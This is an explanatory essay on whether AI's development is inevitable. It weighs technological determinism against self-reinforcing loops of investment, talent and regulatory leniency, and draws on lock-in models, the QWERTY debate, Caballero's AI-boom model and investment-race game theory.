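# Self-reinforcing dynamics that make AI's development seem inevitable: investors, talent and governments

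## What it means to say that AI's path is inevitable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. A handful of companies, called *frontier labs*, train the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They get most of their computing power from *hyperscalers*, companies that run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Investors pay for the chips and buildings long before anyone knows what these will earn, and governments decide how much of this to regulate.

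Investors, engineers and government officials often say that nobody can now change AI's course. Believing this gives a minister little reason to draft a rule and an engineer little reason to turn down a job in AI. But the claim can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

The claim that AI's path is inevitable can mean *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices can delay but not alter. On this view, nature and economics fix the path regardless of what anyone believes.

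It can also mean that people's expectations of one another keep AI on its path. Investors fund AI because they expect progress, researchers go where the money is, and governments are lenient with companies they count on to beat foreign rivals. Each group gives the others a reason to continue. That would be a *feedback loop*, a chain of causes that returns to its start. A feedback loop is reinforcing if it enlarges the first change and balancing if it shrinks it. If AI's path depends on a reinforcing loop, the path could change if the loop weakened.

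Calling AI's path inevitable can also refer to a *sense of inevitability*, the belief that people can't change a technology's path, whether or not they can. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, criticizes both men for presenting the commercial decisions of particular firms as the unfolding of history. The belief has effects even if it is false. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded from it that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible.

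If determinism is true, a pause only delays the outcome. But if a self-reinforcing loop drives AI's development, breaking one link could change the outcome, and if only the belief in inevitability keeps development on its path, a good argument might be enough to change it.

### The determinist case

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for determinism without hedging. They conclude that AI systems able to replace human workers entirely will come whatever anyone decides. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

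They begin with physical constraints. Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. These dependencies form a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. Their main evidence is that inventors working independently often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. They argue that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, also appeared soon after their prerequisites. From the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, the three infer that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 first existed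 around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They add that isolated societies develop in similar ways. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

Economic incentives then push firms and countries to automate. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Firms that see this will beat those that do not, and a country that refuses the technology will fall behind.

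Barnett and colleagues concede that governments stopped human cloning and nearly stopped nuclear power in the United States, but they argue that both are special cases. Nuclear power had substitutes, since coal and gas also heat homes. Nuclear weapons had none, and many countries built them despite international efforts against proliferation. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint is little evidence that it can be stopped. Where the advantage was quick and large, they argue, bans failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, so Barnett and colleagues may have a commercial interest in its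 argument.

### What simultaneous invention can prove

Separate teams have often invented the same thing independently, at least in the case of famous inventions. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which were invented by two or more teams working independently. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses a large set of citation data and reports a similar result for scientific breakthroughs.

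Independent discovery is less common among ordinary discoveries than among celebrated ones. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from whole populations of papers or patents instead of lists of celebrated cases. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that someone else makes the discovery first on roughly 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where teams deposit nearly every protein model in one database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For US patents the figure is about 0.02%. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Important ideas attract more people, and at 10% a year that chance falls to 12%. Clancy infers that the main body of knowledge would develop even if individual researchers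 dropped their ideas, but that the finer details could turn out differently.

Barnett and colleagues are probably right on the broad point that someone would have developed AI. Many people could see in advance that it would matter, and if any one laboratory had never existed, another would very likely have built large language models.

Simultaneous invention shows that a discovery was available at a certain time, but not that its speed, design or use was already settled. Two filings on one day in 1876 are good evidence that a telephone was within reach, but nobody could have worked out from them how fast telephones would spread or who would own the lines. Even Kevin Kelly, who calls the procession of discoveries inevitable in *Progression of the Inevitable*, does not extend that claim to the exact circuit of the microphone or the specific design of the laser. The GPT-4 example has a further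 weakness, because Nvidia's revenue records what customers chose to spend on chips. If expectations drove part of that spending, they also helped determine when the computing power became available.

There is also direct evidence that separated communities diverge. Clancy reports that when the First World War cut scientists off from the other side's journals and conferences, the two camps' research topics drifted further apart each year until the fighting ended. After the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts.

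Drago thinks no case could count against determinism, because determinists can take the fact that societies gave up a technology as proof that it offered no decisive advantage. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas finds similar circular reasoning in the argument from convergence, since anyone who defines civilisations as the societies that built certain things will find that all civilisations built them. These objections do not make determinism false, but they do mean that its supporters have to say beforehand which technologies count as decisive. Barnett and colleagues have done so for AI.

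Clancy's later essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a middle position. Major technologies tend to appear eventually, but people can have a large effect on their timing, sequence and details. He expects strong *path dependence*, meaning that outcomes depend on earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, reaches much the same view in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, yet Canada's independence came slowly and peacefully while India's displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. For AI's effects in the next twenty years, the path its development takes matters more than where it eventually leads.

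### Transformationalists and skeptics

Mark Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of the disagreement over AI's future is about history. They study arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, and sort the participants into two camps.

"Transformationalists" hold that continued development will transform society. Strong transformationalists think this is certain. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge named three mechanisms: steadily accelerating technology, machines that design better machines, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but thinks progress across successive technologies grows exponentially without end. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher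 Nick Bostrom in his 2009 work, think the change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

"Skeptics" doubt that AI will meet such expectations. Weak skeptics also make long-term forecasts, but with different curves. In 2005, Theodore Modis fitted internet adoption to a curve that levels off and expected adoption to stop at about 72% of people. In the United States, it has since passed 90%. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust long-term forecasts altogether.

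The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist without biology and whether we would recognise it, over what span of time predictions make sense, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue at a steady pace or stagnate. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge alone cannot settle any of these questions, so AI experts have less authority here than ministers tend to assume. Their argument is persuasive for forecasts that span many decades, but less so for the next year or two, where measurements of what AI systems can do provide considerable evidence.

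Their conclusion goes further, making the sense of inevitability a possible cause of AI development as well as a by-product. People who believe that AGI is coming, and that the first to build it will gain most, have every reason to hurry. That starts a *race*, in which each side speeds up because it expects the others to and thinks that being first brings most of the reward. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They offer this as an argument and did not measure it.

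### The loop, link by link

A *self-fulfilling expectation* is a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Sociologists have long known about such beliefs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the standard example, in which customers who wrongly think their bank is failing withdraw their savings and so cause it to fail. In AI, the actions that make the belief true would form a chain of five links.

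The first link runs from expectations to money. Investors who expect large returns buy shares and make loans, and companies spend the proceeds on long-lived assets (*capital expenditure*), mainly data centres and chips. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that models of AI's future growth increasingly shape expectations and investment. *Circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, can make the link look stronger than it is, because outsiders may mistake the resulting sales for independent demand.

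Next, companies use the money to attract talent, offering salaries and access to computing power that universities cannot match. Drago regards talent as the bottleneck in the system, because so few people can advance the most capable models that more money does not reliably produce more progress. He suspects that this is why Mechanize tells engineers that the future is already written, though a company certain of the outcome would have little need to recruit for it.

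Researchers then produce progress that investors and ministers can see and react to, such as new models, test scores and products that people use. Some of the gain goes straight back into investment, without passing through politics. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better AI raises a firm's output, which pays for more computing power.

In the fourth link, progress and national rivalry lead to lenient rules. A government that sees its own companies ahead and a foreign competitor close behind may choose *regulatory deference*, which means not making or enforcing a rule because the company is domestic and its rivals are foreign. Companies have an interest in encouraging this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes technology firms amplifying fears of foreign competition to avoid oversight. It also describes a cycle in which talk of an arms race is used to justify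 the behaviour that makes countries insecure.

Lenient rules in turn raise investors' forecasts, because a firm that faces fewer licences, delays and lawsuits can expect more profit. But leniency could also have the opposite effect if a lightly regulated product caused a serious accident, which could frighten investors and lead to harsh laws.

Balancing loops work against this one. When everyone buys chips and hires researchers at once, both become more expensive and each dollar buys less. Results may also disappoint. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, traces a similar chain from finance through infrastructure and capability to productivity, and stresses that productivity can either sustain or challenge the expectations behind further investment. His framework is conceptual, and he did not test it on data. Public resistance may grow as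 well. Jedlička criticises recent scenarios of AI risk for including only reinforcing feedback, and argues that a widely shared forecast of overpowering AI could provoke enough opposition to keep it from coming true.

### Loop gain

How much a reinforcing loop matters depends on its *loop gain*, the share of a change that comes back after one trip round the loop. Suppose good news raises investment by 10 units. With a gain of 0.2, the first trip adds 2 units, the second 0.4, the third 0.08, and so on. For any gain *g* below 1, the total increase is 10 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …), which equals 10 / (1 − *g*). The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

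| Loop gain | Total after 1 trip | After 2 trips | After 10 trips | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 24.4 | 45.7 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 30 | 110 | no limit of its own |
| 1.1 | 21 | 33.1 | 185.3 | no limit of its own |

All four loops are reinforcing, but a reinforcing loop need not make anything inevitable. Its effect depends on its gain, which is the size of each round's push relative to the one before. With a gain of 0.2 the loop barely matters, and with 0.8 it multiplies the first push by five and then growth stops. If the gain is 1 or above, growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a shortage of electricity, money or people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that when AI systems help to build better AI, the feedback alone does not determine how growth will proceed.

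The gain of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If each of the five links passes on 90% of a change (another invented figure), the gain is about 0.59, and an initial push of 10 grows to about 24. Halving the strength of any one link reduces that total to about 14, so someone who wants to weaken the loop can choose whichever link is easiest to weaken. The mechanism that makes a boom look unstoppable would also deepen a slump. With a gain of 0.8, an initial fall of 10 would grow to 50.

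Gain differs from *lock-in*, a state in which leaving a technology costs so much that it persists even if a better one exists. Lock-in can remain after a boom ends. Jedlička's example of lock-in is the railway. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over track width, and such early decisions are hard to undo once companies have laid the rails.

### Two rival explanations

Money, talent and lenient rules could all increase together without reinforcing one another. The simplest alternative explanation is that AI is profitable. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as evidence about AI's future because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". If investors are just judging AI's prospects correctly, their expectations reflect its progress and do little to cause it.

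Later profits do not distinguish between the two, because a self-fulfilling expectation also ends in profits. A better test is a change in expectations unrelated to the technology, such as a general rise in stock market optimism. If investment depends on AI's earning power, spending should soon return to the level those earnings justify. If expectations are self-fulfilling, the extra money should be used to hire more researchers, whose work should speed up progress and attract more money even after the optimism fades.

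The other alternative is a common cause. One striking event, such as the release of a much better model, could persuade investors, researchers and governments separately, without any of them influencing the others. All three would then move after the event, each at its own speed, and an observer could easily mistake the sequence for a chain in which each group influenced the next. A disturbance that reaches only one group would help distinguish the two explanations. A rise in interest rates hits investors first, and a new visa rule hits researchers. If there is only a common cause, the other groups should carry on as before, whereas in a loop the effect should spread. Less money would lead to fewer hires, then slower progress, and then a government with less reason to hold back.

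These explanations can all be partly true. AI may be profitable, a famous release may have prompted everyone to act at once, and a self-reinforcing loop may have enlarged both effects. The loop's contribution is the gain that remains after subtracting what the technology's own returns and the shared event would have produced without it.

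## Economic models in which optimism creates what it predicts

Decades before the AI boom, economists modeled how a small early advantage for one of several rival technologies can grow into a permanent one, because each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. More recently, economists have used models of investors to study whether high share prices can bring about the growth that would justify them.

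### Arthur's model of competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes a market in which people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Nobody switches later. Half of the people (type R) naturally prefer A, and half (type S) prefer B. Both technologies have *increasing returns to adoption*, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people choose it. For example, manufacturers learn from experience, and users gain from sharing a standard.

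Suppose the technologies have these values:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + earlier adopters of A | 6 + earlier adopters of B |
| Type S | 6 + earlier adopters of A | 10 + earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. A type S user gives up B only when A leads by more than 4. Suppose the first nine people arrive in the order R, R, S, R, R, S, R, R, R. A then has seven users and B has two. The next S user would get 6 + 7 = 13 from A and 10 + 2 = 12 from B, so they choose A. That raises A's lead to 6 and gives later S users a stronger reason to choose it too. Once either A or B leads by 5, every later user chooses the leader.

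Which of the two technologies people adopt depends on chance. Suppose the same ten R users and ten S users, with the same tastes, choose in three different orders. If five Rs come first, all twenty people end up with A. If five Ss come first, all twenty end up with B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets ten users.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, treats technology A's lead like a gambler's winnings. Each arriving user moves the lead up or down by one until it reaches an upper or lower limit. If users who value both technologies equally follow their own taste, A's chance of winning is (5 + its lead) / 10, so a one-user lead gives it a 60% chance and a three-user lead gives it 80%. The lead takes an average of 25 arrivals to reach a limit.

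Diminishing returns produce the opposite result. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Under these conditions, a technology loses some of its appeal as it gets ahead, so the market ends up split evenly, whatever order adopters arrive in.

The example also shows why lock-in is hard to undo. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would win S users back to B when A leads by 5, but it would have to exceed 46 when A leads by 50. A government that wants to keep an alternative in use can therefore do so cheaply only at the beginning, while the lead is small.

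A and B are equally good in this example, but in other cases the worse technology can win. Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a variation in which everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. The first user picks A, and so does everyone else, because nobody benefits from being the first to use B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters.

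In this basic model, a technology's value depends only on people who have already chosen it, so expectations play no part. They matter if users also care about later adopters, as they do with a standard. Suppose the users in the first example care about the final number of adopters, and all of them believe that A will finish at least five ahead. S users then choose A from the start, and the belief comes true. If all users believed the same of B, that belief would come true instead. Arthur noted in 1983 that such expectations, "even if founded on very little, can become self-fulfilling".

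Arthur's model applies only partly to AI. His users have to choose A or B because their old equipment has worn out and they can't wait. The model is therefore about which technology wins, and explains little about whether or how fast people adopt new technology. It might help to explain why frontier labs build such similar systems. Moggi (2026) argues along these lines in *The AI Regime*. Companies improve AI mainly through scale, using larger models, more data and more computing power. Engineers build on earlier models and reuse datasets, and advances in hardware and software reinforce each other, so each investment makes the next one in the same direction more worthwhile. Moggi makes this case in words and does not estimate the strength of the effect. If the gains from scale levelled off, Arthur's result would weaken too, because two technologies whose returns have stopped increasing can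 share a market.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row so that salesmen could quickly type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

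QWERTY's lead was small at the start of the 1880s, when the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and a few of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though better engineering had removed the original reason for it.

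David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. As offices bought more QWERTY typewriters, more people had reason to learn the layout, which made the machines more useful to offices. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David also thought expectations magnified QWERTY's small early lead, since a system can win merely because buyers expect it to.

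He concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined the records and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. As Puffert recounts, they showed that the claims for Dvorak's keyboard rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also disputes that the layout was an inferior accident, finding that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, were highly efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced.

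This damages David's claim that the market chose badly much more than his account of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves. According to Puffert, they gave no evidence that any manufacturer did so in the years that mattered, and they never addressed the role of independent typing teachers. Although QWERTY is a poor example of a market stuck with a bad technology, it may still be a good example of a small lead deciding between two technologies of similar quality.

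Liebowitz and Margolis objected more generally in 1995 that if people can see that an alternative is better, someone can make money by promoting it. In the example where everyone ends up with the inferior A, the owner of B could sell below cost until enough people had joined and then raise the price. Puffert replies that early on, neither users nor suppliers may know which technology will turn out better. AI investors are used to funding years of losses, so an approach that was plainly better than today's would probably attract money. An approach that only might be better would have to compete with one that already works.

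### Promises that become requirements

Sociologists have described a related process in which nobody's payoff has to change. In the 1990s Harro van Lente and Arie Rip wrote about a cycle of promises and requirements. Researchers need money and attention, so they promise that a technique will do something valuable. If funders accept the promise, they put it on their agenda and attach targets to it. The researchers then have to meet those targets and their competitors have to keep up, so one option among many becomes something the field must do.

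One case is membrane technology, an umbrella term for research on synthetic filters. Scientists and officials used the term to argue for support before much of a field existed. As money and programmes followed, researchers began to organise their work around the term, and the field became real.

In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup and colleagues brought such studies together. They argue that expectations attract investment and also help people who never meet to coordinate, since people who share a picture of the future can predict what the others are likely to do. But early promises are often too strong, and disappointment can damage a field's credibility for years.

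The same could easily happen in AI. An AI company that tells its investors when it expects to build a certain system has set itself a deadline, and its rivals' investors will want a date too. However, case studies like these can't show how strong the effect is, because sociologists tend to pick technologies that attracted bold promises, and it is often unclear whether a promise caused the work that followed or was just a good forecast of it.

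### Caballero's model of the AI boom

The most developed model of optimism in AI is in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026). People usually argue about whether AI companies' share prices are justified or a bubble. The paper describes a third possibility, in which prices are too high but the boom permanently changes the economy. In the model, workers spend all their wages and own nothing, while capitalists own all the capital.

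In the model, high valuations cause investment. Economists measure valuation by *Tobin's q*, the market value of capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If a data centre costs $1 billion to build and the market values it at $1.3 billion, *q* is 1.3 and building more of them looks attractive. Caballero's investment equation is

growth rate of capital = ψ log *q* − δ

where log is the natural logarithm, ψ is how strongly investment responds to valuation, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. He illustrates the model with ψ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05. With these numbers, capital stays constant when *q* is about 1.13. If optimism raises *q* to 1.3, capital grows by about 5.5% a year, and if *q* falls to 1, capital shrinks by 5%.

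Normally each additional machine earns less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use the machines. But AI capital does workers' tasks, so adding it is like adding workers. The return on capital therefore stops falling until companies run short of data, power or the ability to reorganise themselves. The income from the AI's work goes to its owners, and the workers' share of national income falls.

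Capitalists in the model like having wealth for its own sake, and they save more readily as they get richer. When saving is plentiful, people accept a lower return on it. In the long run the interest rate is

*R* = ρ / (1 + θ*W*)

where *W* is the capitalists' wealth, ρ is their impatience to consume and θ is how much they value wealth itself. The formula follows from two conditions. In a stable economy, capitalists spend exactly what their wealth earns, so consumption is *R* × *W*. The rate they require is their impatience minus θ times their consumption. Combining the two gives the formula, in which the interest rate falls as wealth rises.

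Capital can stay at a given level only if it earns enough to cover wear and the interest rate. An ordinary economy has one such level, but an economy with AI can have three, because the return on capital stays flat for a while as the interest rate keeps falling. The table uses Caballero's illustrative numbers. The capital stocks are his results, and the other rows follow from his formulas.

| | Low state | Threshold | High state |
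|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101.2 | 103.5 |

The low and high states are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. If prices are rational, an economy with less capital than in the middle state returns to the low state, and one with more moves to the high state. Capital is a third larger in the high state than in the low one, and wages are higher, although workers get a smaller share of total income. *q* is the same in both states, so an economy can stay in the high state without overpriced shares.

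The result depends on how capitalists save. If θ is zero, so that the interest rate does not fall as they get richer, generally only one stable state remains. The result also depends on how much AI the economy can use, because the high state may not exist if companies hit their limits early.

### Why the boom needs a mistake

An economy in the low state can't reach the high state through accurate forecasts alone. Share prices can jump overnight, but companies take years to build capital, and the low interest rate that would justify more capital comes only after capitalists have become richer. Caballero shows that no path of rational prices leads from the initial capital stock to the high state, even if every investor expects all the others to invest. A path that starts with a higher price eventually becomes impossible, for example because capitalists have nothing left to consume.

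Over-optimism can start the move. Suppose investors believe that AI capital earns *x* percentage points a year more than it does. They pay more for it, *q* rises and companies build more of it. In Caballero's illustration, *x* has to be at least 0.29 points at the start. Once companies begin to use AI, the minimum *x* shrinks as capital grows, reaching zero at the threshold.

The belief also has to last. Investors gradually correct their beliefs as they see actual returns, and an initial error of *x* points shrinks to *x* / (1 + *ht*) after *t* years, where *h* is how fast they learn at first. Caballero compares two economies in which investors start out 5 points too optimistic. When *h* is 0.05, they are still 3.3 points too optimistic after ten years, and the economy gets past the threshold. When *h* is 1, the error halves in the first year and is below half a point after ten, and the move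 fails. If investors learn fast enough, no initial level of optimism that the model allows is enough.

If the correction comes before the threshold, share prices drop suddenly. It is no longer profitable to replace all the data centres as they wear out, so capital shrinks back to its original level. If the correction comes after the threshold, share prices also fall, but interest rates are moving towards a level at which the larger capital stock pays for itself.

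So optimism in this model creates only part of what it predicts. It leads to more capital and higher wages, but the extra return investors expected never arrives, and they consume less during the boom to pay for the investment. Strictly speaking, their optimism is a mistaken belief with lasting effects rather than a self-fulfilling expectation.

In Caballero's model, workers seem to take no risk, because wages never fall below their starting level even if the boom fails. This should not reassure anyone much, because the model has no unemployment, no banks that could collapse and no workers with pensions in AI shares. Its loop runs only through share prices, investment and saving, so it also leaves out most of the loop that runs through researchers and governments. In the model, more investment buys more AI capital but does not make AI better, and politicians never relax rules.

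### The January and July versions

Caballero first released the paper in January 2026, with a different message. The original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You gotta' believe!*, described the boom as "rational but fragile". Caballero's February text explains how such a boom could be rational. Investors become optimistic together, share prices jump and companies invest. Capitalists grow richer, and interest rates eventually fall. Investors foresee those lower rates, so the high prices are reasonable from the start and, Caballero wrote, "not a symptom of irrational exuberance".

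A crash could be just as rational as the boom. If investors lost confidence partway through, even without any bad news about the technology, prices would fall, companies would invest less and capital would shrink, which would prove the pessimists right. In this version, expectations of a boom and of a crash are both fully self-fulfilling.

The July version drops the claim that a boom can start this way. Rational pricing now keeps the economy in the low state, and only overestimated returns can move it out. The boom usually ends when investors learn from disappointing returns and prices fall, whereas in the earlier version a change of mood was enough to end it.

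Caballero changed several assumptions between the versions, including how capitalists decide how much to save. The result is sensitive to these assumptions, since a rational, self-fulfilling AI boom appears in one reasonable version of the model but not in the other. Optimism affects investment in both.

In the earlier version, investors can end the boom partway through just by losing faith in one another, but in the July version they can undo it only until capital reaches the threshold. After that, more realistic beliefs would lower the price of AI shares, but the extra capital would remain.

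### Repeated booms and busts

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) gets a much less orderly result than Caballero's model, in which the economy has one boom and then settles down. An AI winter is a collapse in funding for AI and interest in it, like the one that followed the boom of the 1980s. Roman and Bertolotti's model contains no interest rates, saving or beliefs about the future. Investment increases when products meet demand.

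One model begins with a single product. Supply grows with investment, and investment grows when supply meets demand. But supply also uses up demand, which then takes time to recover, as hunger does after a meal. The equations resemble those for predator and prey populations. Investors keep adding supply after demand has begun to run out. When investment falls, demand recovers and the cycle can start again.

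The outcome depends on how strongly investment responds to sales. With the model's baseline numbers, a response rate below 0.001 is too weak to keep the product on the market. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply and demand settle at steady levels. Above 0.005, booms and busts repeat indefinitely, even without any outside disturbance to the market.

Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies, each linked on average to five others. Progress in one increases the potential market for those linked to it, as the transistor did for the rest of computing. They call the speed of this effect the diffusion rate. At a diffusion rate of 0.001, the network overshoots and then settles down. At 0.005, with the same investment response, it has irregular booms and busts that generally get larger until demand collapses to zero. Two simulations with almost identical starting points soon differ completely,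 so nobody could predict when each bust would come.

The potential market keeps growing during these cycles, which could easily convince investors that growth has no limit. A bust can then happen even while the technology is becoming more useful.

Still, there are good reasons to doubt that the model describes AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate types of behaviour and did not fit them to AI investment. Their closest comparison is with trade in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership that were briefly popular with speculators, and many different models could produce a similarly jagged line. The assumption that sales use up demand is also questionable for AI, because a company that uses it to answer customers needs it again the next day. Their policy advice is hard to reconcile with their results. They recommend spreading innovations more widely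 between technologies, but a higher diffusion rate makes their network unstable. They suggest that open standards would help by making the network less dependent on a few central technologies, which is a separate effect.

In both models, rising investment can lead to a fall. They differ mainly in what remains afterwards. In Caballero's model, capitalists keep replacing the new capital if they have built enough of it, because their own wealth has made it cheaper to finance. Roman and Bertolotti's model has no comparable mechanism, and each boom uses up the demand it depends on.

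### From possibility to evidence

A model can prove that a loop is logically possible and show what it requires. Caballero's model is a counterexample to the claim that overpriced shares can only waste money. He described the February version as "a possibility argument". David was similarly careful about QWERTY, writing that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way".

The requirements are useful because researchers can check some of them. Arthur's lock-in occurs only if returns keep increasing as a technology spreads. Caballero's high state requires owners of capital to save more readily as they get richer, and his transition requires investors to be slow to notice disappointing returns. If AI companies earned what investors expected, ordinary profitability would explain the boom better than his July model.

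Other parts are much harder to check. Nobody knows whether a real economy has such a threshold, or where it would be. Booms that succeed and booms that fail can begin with the same optimism, rising share prices and new data centres. Figures on AI spending can show that a boom is under way, but in its early years they can't show whether it will succeed.

The investors in Caballero's model also act only on the returns they expect. Fear that a competitor will finish first, the central motive in economists' models of contests, doesn't lead them to build faster.

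## Models of races between companies and between governments

A race can make companies spend more than any of them would like, even if they all judge the technology and their markets correctly, because some of the customers each company wins are taken from its rivals. In Caballero's July model, by contrast, a boom starts only if investors overestimate AI's returns.

### Two firms and one market

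In this example, which uses invented numbers, two AI companies, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends on data centres. Each can spend $10 billion or $30 billion. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B spends 10 | B spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 10 | 40, 40 | 15, 45 |
| A spends 30 | 45, 15 | 20, 20 |

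If B spends 10, A earns 40 by also spending 10 and 45 by spending 30, which wins A three-quarters of the market. If B spends 30, A earns 15 by spending 10 and 20 by spending 30. A earns more by spending 30 whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both spend 30 and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 40 each by both spending 10. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

The extra $40 billion doesn't change market shares, but it makes the firms more vulnerable if the market is smaller than expected. If the market turns out to be worth only $50 billion, each firm loses $5 billion, whereas at the lower level of spending each would have made $15 billion.

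If the firms could spend any amount, each would settle on $25 billion, where one more dollar of spending wins one more dollar of revenue. Four firms would spend $75 billion in total. When B raises its spending from $10 billion to $20 billion, A's best reply rises only from about $22 billion to $25 billion, and if B spent $50 billion, A would cut back to about $21 billion. The loop gain is low, so rivalry in this example raises spending to a wasteful level, where it stays instead of growing without limit.

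### The BIS model of AI investment

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, applies this logic to the AI boom. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the market's revenue. A firm that invests more raises its own chance of winning one of these positions and lowers its rivals' chances, but it ignores the effect on its rivals. As a result, the firms together invest more capital than the technology's benefits to society justify.

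Firms can also get a head start by committing money before they know how much customers will pay. Many borrow to do so, or use circular financing. If revenue then disappoints, indebted firms have to sell equipment. AI hardware is specialised, so few buyers outside the industry want it, and prices fall. *The AI investment race* finds that the losses grow with the amount of debt. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. One firm's failure can also spread to others through the stakes and loans that connect them, especially if the network is concentrated.

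Rungcharoenkitkul based the model's numbers on company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which he describes as conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers do not buy much more when prices fall. This makes sense because much of the extra revenue a firm earns from new data centres then comes from its rivals rather than from new business.

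Neither ratio measures waste. A firm's accounts can show how much it has borrowed, but not how many firms will eventually share the market or how customers will respond to cheaper AI. One change in the assumption about demand doubles the estimate. The direction of the result also depends on the winner-take-most assumption, which is weaker if a dozen companies can sell similar models at a profit.

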